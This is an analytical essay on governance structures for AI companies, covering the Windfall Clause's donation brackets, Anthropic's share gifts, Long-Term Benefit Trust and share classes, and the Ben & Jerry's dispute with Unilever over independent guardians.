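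A harder problem is that the two purposes of a cap conflict. The cap must be high enough to compensate investors for the chance of losing everything, but it removes their interest in further profit only if it is so low that the company has already reached it. A 100-times cap might serve both purposes at different times, by rewarding the risk in the early years and leaving investors indifferent to further growth once their claims would be worth several hundred times the stake without the cap. They would still want the money sooner rather than later, and in the years before the company reached the cap they would have the fears that Weiss describes.

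Weiss's example also gives each shareholder a veto over safety decisions. Without it, shareholders could influence those decisions only through informal control, such as threatening to stop supplying money. At OpenAI in 2019, the power to put safety first came from the nonprofit's authority over the partnership, which was a separate term of the deal.

### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise to give away a percentage of its profits, rather than everything above a cap. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no company could earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to people harmed by the technology. For example, it could pay for retraining or support workers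 for whom no jobs were left.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it would be unfair for a few companies to collect enormous profits from AI if humanity at large shared the risks of developing it but not the rewards. They also argue that people who receive part of the gains will be less likely to demand drastic political action against the new economy, which gives companies a selfish reason to sign.

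The proposed commitment works like an income tax with brackets. The brackets are set as percentages of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so they grow with the global economy. A company donates nothing from yearly profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It donates 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of any profit between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything higher. The company therefore always keeps at least half of each extra dollar and still has a reason to earn it.

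O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they put world output at $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The donation comes to $488.12 billion:

| Part of the profit | Share of world output | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $2,412 billion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Last $2,320 billion | Above 1% | 20% | $464 billion |
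| **$5,000 billion in all** | **1.9%** | | **$488.12 billion** |

The company gives away less than 10 percent of its profit, and almost all of the donation comes from the 20 percent bracket. The 50 percent rate would begin only at a profit of $26.8 trillion.

The clause is therefore much gentler on investors than OpenAI's cap. In the earlier example with the longer odds, suppose the company's donations cut the top outcome from 1,000 times the stake to 500, which is more than the clause could ever take. The average would still be 5.9 times the stake, well above the 2.59 that investors need. Investors also continue to gain from success at every level, so the clause gives them less reason to become timid in the way that Weiss fears. But the public receives much less than it would under a 100-times cap, which would send 900 times the stake to the nonprofit if the company reached the 1,000-times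 outcome.

O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what signing would cost a company in 2019. They assumed a 1 percent chance that the company would reach the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owe the same donation every year. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, they calculated a present value of $64.9 billion if the company succeeds, or $649 million after allowing for the 1 percent chance. They multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, but the standard method divides by 1.1, which gives about $108 billion and $1.08 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found the cost to be about 60 percent more than the $414 million in cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The corrected cost is about 2.6 times Gilead's donation.

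A large company could afford even the higher figure, and their legal argument depends on that. American courts usually let directors give company money to charity if the gift plausibly benefits the company, and they judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options later brought Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that did not make the grant excessive.

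The argument weakens as success becomes more likely. If a company had a 20 percent chance of the same profits, the corrected cost of signing would be about $22 billion, and shareholders could argue more convincingly that the directors were giving away their money. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have a stronger defence. For other companies, the clause is easiest to adopt while a payout still looks unlikely.

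The leading AI developers are still far from owing anything by the clause's own measure. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first donation would be due at a yearly profit of $120 billion, and the 20 percent rate would start at $1.2 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Before the costs that the adjustment leaves out, that is a profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter, or $7.4 billion over a year, which equals 0.006 percent of world output. Anthropic's profit would have to grow about sixteenfold before the company owed a donation.

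That could happen quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in that quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. If that growth and its margin held, its profit would pass $120 billion in about two years, although few companies sustain such growth for long.

Established technology groups such as Alphabet and Microsoft, whose yearly profits have already reached around $100 billion, are much closer to the first bracket, but they would owe little under the clause even after reaching it. A company that earned $150 billion would owe 1 percent of its profit above $120 billion. That comes to $300 million, or 0.2 percent of its total profit. At $1.2 trillion it would still owe less than 1 percent of the total. O'Keefe and colleagues chose small early payments to show that signatories mean to keep the promise and to test whether the system works. Anyone who thinks AI companies should already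 be sharing their profits would need to argue for lower brackets.

A common objection is that governments should tax such profits and let elected politicians decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall. They reply that a voluntary clause could start sooner, because it needs the agreement of individual companies instead of political majorities. They add that it could release a company from part of its promise if taxes and donations together became too heavy, and that it could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. This last reply is the strongest, because a few countries are likely to collect most of the tax on AI profits while workers everywhere compete with the technology. But a tax binds every company in its territory, including those that would never sign.

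Another objection is that companies will find ways around the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues share this worry, but think that careful drafting, monitoring and enforcement can deal with much of it. They accept that the clause alone cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks its word. A company could also owe less without breaking its word, by spending its revenue on more computing power year after year and reporting little profit, or by earning the money through a related company that never signed. Like a purpose trust, a promise to humanity in general needs someone with the right to enforce it. Shares avoid some of these problems because they gain value when a company grows, even if it reports no profit.

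### Gifts of shares at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced a plan to give shares to a Public Benefit Fund, starting with 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs.

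The growing stake resembles a mild windfall commitment. If the baseline is $1 trillion, the fund's 5 percent is worth $50 billion. If the company's value then rises to $1.5 trillion and the board adds the extra 2 percent, the fund has $105 billion. The fund has gained $55 billion, or 11 percent of the $500 billion increase, and the other shareholders are still far better off than before. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the arrangement leaves each increase in the stake to the board's discretion.

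The fund holds 846.8 million nonvoting Class N shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it sold shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At that price, the fund's holding was worth about $70 billion.

It is less clear who will decide how to spend this money. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic preferred an LLC to a charity because an LLC allows several kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.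 The owner of an LLC ordinarily controls it, so Anthropic's board or the people it appoints would direct the grants unless the fund's rules give that power to someone else.

Anthropic's gift goes to its own subsidiary, whereas OpenAI's 2019 arrangement directed excess profits to a nonprofit that stood above the company and had its own board. Delaware law, as Weiss notes, lets an LLC's founding agreement narrow or remove the duties of the people who run it, so the public's protection may depend heavily on the agreement's terms. An independent board with a duty to the intended recipients would make the gift more credible, and the board would not need a vote in Anthropic to do its job.

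Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), or 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, according to Lichtenberg. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, so together the pledges cover some 1.3 billion shares, which are roughly 8 percent of the company and worth about $112 billion at the listing price. EconoTimes reports that the fund and earlier pledges together commit about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public benefit.

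The founders are giving away their own shares, so outside investors lose nothing and need no compensation. The fund's shares come from the company, so every other shareholder's part of the business shrinks slightly as the fund gives away the value of those shares. Unlike buyers in the November listing, earlier investors could not allow for this in the price they paid, so the stockholders' vote on the fund is more than a formality.

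Neither gift gives its recipients control of Anthropic. The founders' main voting power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company the seven of them own. That share carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how to cast that vote. The fund's own shares could gain votes. According to Anthropic's registration statement, Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. A charity that received them would share the remaining 49.9 percent of the vote with the other Class A shareholders.

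## The view that independent trustees should choose the directors: Anthropic's share classes

A company can give away much of its profits without changing who controls its board. Anthropic has also tried to change who chooses the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with at most five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company but can elect and remove most of its directors. Investors keep their claim on the profits, but the directors answer mainly to the trustees.

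### Anthropic's case for the trust

Anthropic set out its reasons in 2023, when it created the trust in its present form. The argument starts from externalities, the harms and benefits a deal brings to people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve outsiders less well as a company's effects on them grow. It thought AI's effects might be larger than any before, ranging from threats to national security to great improvements in health, and that laws and social norms had not caught up.

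As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already gave its directors the legal freedom to put the public first. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue directors, and they had no reason to reward directors for using that freedom. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no money at stake.

The trustees have the same purpose as the company, so they must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic expected them to intervene in rare and extreme events, not in everyday business. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if a rival then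 reached the market first.

This is a good argument against letting only stockholders judge directors, but a regulator could also protect outsiders from a company's decisions. Anthropic essentially replied in 2023 that such regulation did not yet exist.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain that the founders think safety and commercial success go together, since the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This belief may limit how often the trustees act, because trustees who share it will find few occasions on which the public interest requires the company to slow down.

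### From one director to a majority

The idea dates from soon after Anthropic's founding. Documents from the company's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company looked for weaknesses in the plan, and then replaced the committee with the trust.

The trust could at first elect one of five directors. According to Morley and colleagues, this would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It also created a board seat elected by its newer investors, so that they would still be represented.

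Anthropic gave two reasons for increasing the trustees' power slowly. It could correct mistakes in an experimental design before the trustees had much power, and it thought that young companies work best with few people to consult. As a company grows and affects more people, checks on its leaders become more valuable.

Zinner reports that in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors. But in early October, only three of these four seats were filled, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The trustees had chosen Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

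The board had three other directors. Ordinary shareholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so if the two groups had split evenly during those months, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter unless he had a conflict of interest. This weakness came from how the trustees used their power rather than from the charter, because they could have removed it at any time by filling the seat.

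### The five classes since the listing

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it divided its common stock into five classes. Anthropic described the classes in its registration statement, and Zinner reports the prospectus's final figures for votes and board seats.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | Full | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in all |
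| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The trust, which has one share | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own, which has one share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The "general vote" covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger. It also elects the three directors the trust does not choose.

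Classes T, F and E carry votes without profits, although Class T originally had a very small financial claim, according to Morley and colleagues.

The Class F share has 50.1 percent of the general vote however many other shares exist. By contrast, founders of technology companies typically hold shares with ten votes each, so their power shrinks as they sell those shares or as the company issues more stock.

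Class E shares give employees a say that they cannot sell. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. This gives them a reason to stay, or at least to avoid competitors if they leave.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a pension fund buys 20 percent of the Class A shares. Class A has 49.9 percent of the general vote, so the fund has 9.98 percent. If it tries to replace one of the three directors elected by the general vote, the founders can outvote it with their 50.1 percent, even if every other Class A shareholder supports it. The fund has no part in choosing the other four directors, so it cannot elect anyone. Anthropic told investors in its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

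The founders are in nearly the reverse position, with a larger share of the votes than of the profits. Their Class A shares entitle them to about 10 percent of the profits, while their Class F shares alone carry 50.1 percent of the general vote, a wedge of about 40 percentage points. If they donate 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent of the company and the wedge will grow to about 48 points.

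Recipients of donated shares do not always control the votes. Rijo found two agreements among the filing's exhibits that permanently give Dario Amodei the votes attached to two charities' shares. The charities can benefit from Anthropic's success, but they can't use their shares to challenge how Amodei runs the company as chief executive.

The trustees elect four directors and the founders, in practice, elect three. However, Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats also needs someone else's approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

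Selling the company would require the support of both the founders and the directors elected by the trustees. Those directors can outvote the rest of the board on a merger if all four seats are filled and they vote together. The founders alone decide the general vote that must follow, so a buyer could not complete the purchase without them, even with the support of every public shareholder.

If the trustees thought a model's release was reckless, they could advise against it but not forbid it. Like other voting shareholders, they would have to replace directors to change the plan. This process is better suited to a slow disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over a launch planned for next week.

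The trustees' power to choose directors is more useful if they get early warning. Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops presumes that the notice was meant to let them act through their directors before it was too late. The examples in Loops do not include ordinary product launches, although these are the decisions that come up most often.

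Directors must also use their own judgment rather than take orders from whoever elected them, and a director with a secure reputation elsewhere may not fear removal. The trustees' influence over what an AI system does therefore depends mostly on choosing the right directors.

### When the founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders (four, while all seven remain) decides how to cast the Class F votes. They could fail to reach a majority if someone abstained or if they divided among several candidates for the board. The Class F votes would then split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes.

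If the founders deadlock, the imaginary pension fund's 20 percent of Class A also influences the Class F vote, so its share of the general vote rises from 10 percent to about 20 percent. Class A investors could then elect three directors against the wishes of some of the founders. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements, and it allows the company to hold a vote even if they don't.

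Founders can lose their place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Reuters' account of a draft of the filing, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

The draft that Reuters saw counted "co-founders or their successors". If only the founders count, Class F will end when the fifth of them leaves, though that might take decades. If someone the group trusts can succeed each founder, Class F could outlive them all, and the case for it could then no longer rest on the founders' personal qualities.

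The trust's share has no end date. Once Class F is gone, the public will elect three directors through its Class A shares, and the trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from then on, which overstates the trustees' role because they would still work through directors and executives. But they would no longer face a single owner who controlled every other shareholder vote.

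### Who can overrule the trust

Published accounts of how to override the trustees seem to contradict each other, largely because they describe different sets of rules.

The 2023 rules allowed important changes to the trust or its powers in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained its board majority. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and justified it on the grounds that the trust was experimental. The required majority grew with the trust's power, because the company would have more experience of the arrangement and more would depend on it.

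The legal scholars Fried and Reiter call this kind of rule a kill switch. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large the majority had to be, though one reported figure is 85 percent. At that level, shareholders with just over 15 percent of the votes could have kept the trust in place.

Critics objected that Anthropic had not disclosed the stockholder voting threshold. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but the post was less convincing as a prediction that stockholders would overrule the trustees. A threshold as high as 85 percent would require nearly all the investors to agree, and they would have to attack the company's best-known safety measure in public.

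Anthropic adopted a charter in September 2026, shortly before it listed. Loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. They could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. But Loops presumed that the trust agreement, a separate document that was still private, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The charter is therefore compatible with the failsafe of 2023, provided the failsafe was in the trust agreement.

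On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. Anyone can now check the terms, so most of the earlier criticism about secrecy no longer applies.

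According to Mowshowitz, who read that registration statement, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Presumably this is one of the limited matters on which Class E votes. Public investors can't overrule the trust through the general vote without the founders' help, because all the Class A shares together carry just under half the votes.

Under the new failsafe, the trustees have to worry about the founders, who include the executives the board is supposed to oversee, instead of investors, who might lose money if the directors were too cautious. The trust is now less well protected against a founder who sincerely believes that the trustees are wrong, though it is better protected against the pursuit of profit if the founders care more about safety than investors do.

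A founder who wanted to remove an obstructive trust would then have to persuade the employees who build the models, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety. That is a real obstacle, but these employees also work for the founders and often own shares themselves. Those who object strongly enough to leave for a rival lose their vote, so over time the remaining voters are likely to be those who agree with management.

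### What the trustees have done

Most of the trustees' known decisions are appointments, both of directors and of their own successors. Of the five trustees Anthropic's board picked in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. One place was vacant, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced that July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

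None of these four made a career in AI safety research. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees are meant to have, and the original five included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Another forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, made a similar complaint about the board, saying that at least one of the trust's directors had shown no concern about existential risk.

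Trustees have to recognise a technical danger before they can tell that a director is ignoring it. They do not need to test models themselves, and someone who led a central bank through the 2008 crisis has some experience of rare disasters. But a group without a technical specialist must rely on advice, and much of the best-informed advice will come from the company. In 2023 the trustees could also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably needed, although the company could refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly excessive cost.

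The trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But although trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, they can acquire one afterward, and a trustee who hopes for a senior post there has a reason not to annoy its executives. A rule that former trustees must wait several years before joining the company would remove that reason with few drawbacks.

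The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. They reportedly advised on the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with such strong cybersecurity skills that Anthropic offered it only through a restricted programme. This is the clearest reported case of the trustees taking part in a deployment decision, and it involved the kind of question the trust was meant for. It is unclear whether their advice changed the outcome, since the executives might have restricted the model anyway.

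Less is known about the trustees' part in Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause development regardless of what its rivals did. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the registration statement, because Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

The trustees may have agreed to the change. A reasonable person could think that a pause by one careful company would only hand the lead to less careful ones. If the trustees agreed for that reason, the trust did its job and reached a conclusion that its critics dislike. If they objected, they failed to stop the change. These possibilities have very different implications for how much the trust can do, and outsiders cannot tell which is true unless the trustees explain what they advised. They could do so in Anthropic's planned series of annual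 reports, the first of which, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with a commentary from the trust.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a trust restrains a company. An effective trust may rarely have to remove anyone, because executives avoid proposals that its directors would reject, so it would look much like a trust that does nothing. The difference should appear in a serious conflict between safety and revenue, but none of the known episodes was an open conflict of that kind.

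### Who chooses the trustees

The trust moves power away from investors, but nobody outside Anthropic and the trust has a vote on who the trustees are. That includes the workers, customers and citizens whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews, and the trustees have since elected their successors by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit.

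Morley and colleagues defend letting the trustees choose their own successors by comparison with hospitals and other nonprofits that sell services, whose directors do the same. One clear advantage is that the trustees don't owe their places to the investors or executives they are meant to check. Their short terms force them to reconsider each other every year. The original rules also required them to consult the chief executive and the directors about new trustees, and they must now give a committee of the board advance notice of an appointment.

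The comparison with hospitals is limited because a poorly governed hospital loses patients and may lose its licence, and in most places people can go to another one. The yearly review also provides only mild accountability, since trustees who get on well have little reason to remove one another. Five trustees who choose people like themselves can stay honest and independent for decades and still share the same blind spots.

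The rules on enforcement raise a similar doubt. In 2023 the trust agreement let Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough, sue neglectful trustees. They are the most likely to complain that the trustees have been too cautious. The agreement gave people outside the company no right to make the trustees do their job, even if they were harmed because the trustees were too lax.

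The trust is independent, but it does not represent the public, as democratic governance would require. Its defenders can answer that the argument about externalities requires only independence. The members of a representative body would have to be elected or drawn by lot from the public, and they might know less and be easier to pressure. But the trustees' authority then rests entirely on the quality of their judgment, so it is more important that the public can see how they use that judgment.

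### Why the founders gained votes

The founders' new power is harder to reconcile with giving control to a wider group. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra votes, and that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholder pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked its shareholders to approve the plan. Asking for consent matters because earlier investors had paid partly for their votes.

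Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It can cite, for example, its decision not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well. It told investors that it made this choice to keep its computing power for research and safety. Public shareholders who controlled three board seats and every merger vote might have pushed for those products, or for a sale to the highest bidder.

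The group also spreads power more widely than most founder-controlled companies do. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win a vote, and the seven have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020. The Class F share pays them nothing, so they can't profit by selling the votes separately.

These reasons favor the founders over short-term investors, but they don't show that the founders need less oversight. Several founders hold senior jobs at the company, so they now choose three of the directors who supervise their own work. They also have some control over the only known override of the trust that chooses the other four. The group is also closed, and it doesn't include everyone Anthropic calls a founder. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still thinks it fair to describe Mann as a co-founder.

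Anthropic could also have protected itself from shareholders by giving the trust the share with 50.1 percent of the vote. The trustees would then have chosen the whole board, and outside investors would have been just as powerless. The one advantage of the founders' version is that two separate groups must agree before anyone can sell the company. But employees, customers or a public body could have held the second veto over a sale, and none of them would have been supervising themselves.

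## The view that self-appointed trustees harm investors and the mission

Anthropic's trustees elect most of the company's directors, choose their own successors and have no claim on its profits. Critics of separation think this combination is dangerous. They argue that people who can lose money from a decision should have a say in it, and that people with no financial stake may use their power badly even by their own standards.

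### Why those who bear the risk usually vote

A company pays its shareholders last. Staff, suppliers and lenders have contracts that fix what the company owes them, and shareholders own whatever remains. Suppose a company worth $100 million owes a bank $60 million. If a bad decision cuts the company's value to $80 million, the bank can still collect its $60 million, but what remains for shareholders falls from $40 million to $20 million. Shareholders bear the whole loss, and they would have kept the whole gain from a good decision, so they have a strong reason to want the company run well.

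Shareholders could try to protect themselves by contract, as the bank does, but nobody can list every decision a company will face. Someone who invested in an AI developer in 2021 could have asked for a clause about dividends, but could hardly have asked for one about withholding a model because of hacking skills that nobody yet expected. A vote lets investors replace people who handle unforeseen decisions badly. Without a vote, they may have no remedy unless the directors break a legal duty. They can sell their shares, but only at a price that already reflects the bad decision.

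A lower purchase price can compensate new investors for caution they expect, but it doesn't prevent waste, whereas a vote can. This is a good argument for giving investors votes, but only where the losses fall on investors. If a bad decision also poisoned a river, shareholders' votes would not protect the people downstream.

### Too little or too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) raise a similar worry about guardians, who can put a company's mission above its investors' returns. They call self-appointed guardians "agents without principals", meaning they act for others but answer to nobody. Investors cannot dismiss them for poor work, and the company cannot reward them for good work because benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit.

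Earlier critics mostly predicted that such guardians would do too little to protect the mission. The company needs investors' money and its partners' help, its founders are hard to replace, and many employees own shares, so guardians face constant pressure to put profit ahead of the mission. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians may also go too far, because nobody can restrain them, and pursue the mission in ways that cost investors a great deal and then backfire.

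The guardians' job includes giving up profit when the mission requires it, so harm to investors does not by itself show that they have failed. Fried and Reiter count an arrangement as a failure when it produces "double trouble", meaning that the guardians harm investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it.

They find only three companies whose guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at the first two, and both companies had a public crisis. OpenAI's came in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Fried discloses giving expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper.

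### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes as well as to make money. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak. In April 2000 its board accepted an offer from the consumer goods group Unilever of $43.60 a share, which Unilever (2000) valued at $326 million. The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000) reported that the offer was nearly 25 percent above the market price and that neither founder favoured a sale, but shareholders were pressing for one. Page and Katz (2012) point out that the board could instead have tested its takeover defences.

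To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share control. It became the only shareholder and appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's operations and finances. An independent board took charge of the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Nine of the board's eleven members chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. According to Food Online (2000), two of the directors could also sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement.

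The old shareholders sold for cash, so Unilever would bear any later cost of the guardians. Because Unilever knew the terms when it agreed to the price, it had little to complain about by the standard of fair payment for new investors.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure that would have devastated the local economy. If so, the board protected people who had no vote, as its supporters would hope.

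### The decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The licence also covered areas Israel had occupied in 1967, and from about 2014 activists urged the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal became chair in 2018. On July 19, 2021, at the board's insistence and over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

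The announcement also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added that line against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a seller from refusing customers because of their location, so the company could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether.

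At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Zinger sued both companies, and some of Unilever's investors sued Unilever. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, about thirty times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the Israeli business outright, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. Zinger, whose licence had been about to end, could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

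The independent directors sued Unilever that July for breaking the 2000 agreement. In a December settlement, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy from Palestinian almond growers, and later fixed the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The directors sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked the donations, failed to pay the almond growers and stopped Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found that it acted reasonably in rejecting Mittal's first choice of recipients.

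### How the owner removed the guardians

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a separate listed business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. New bylaws then limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including time already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. For a while the board had two members, both appointed by the owner.

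Each side accuses the other of misconduct. In *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, accuses Unilever of threatening the independent directors and freezing their pay. Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behaviour in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The foundation said in July that it might have to stop work unless its funding resumed, according to Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026). Magnum replied that it was committed to paying.

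On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed much of the directors' second lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Days later the company named three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). It also said it planned to replace the foundation. Cohen said that the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson said that the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

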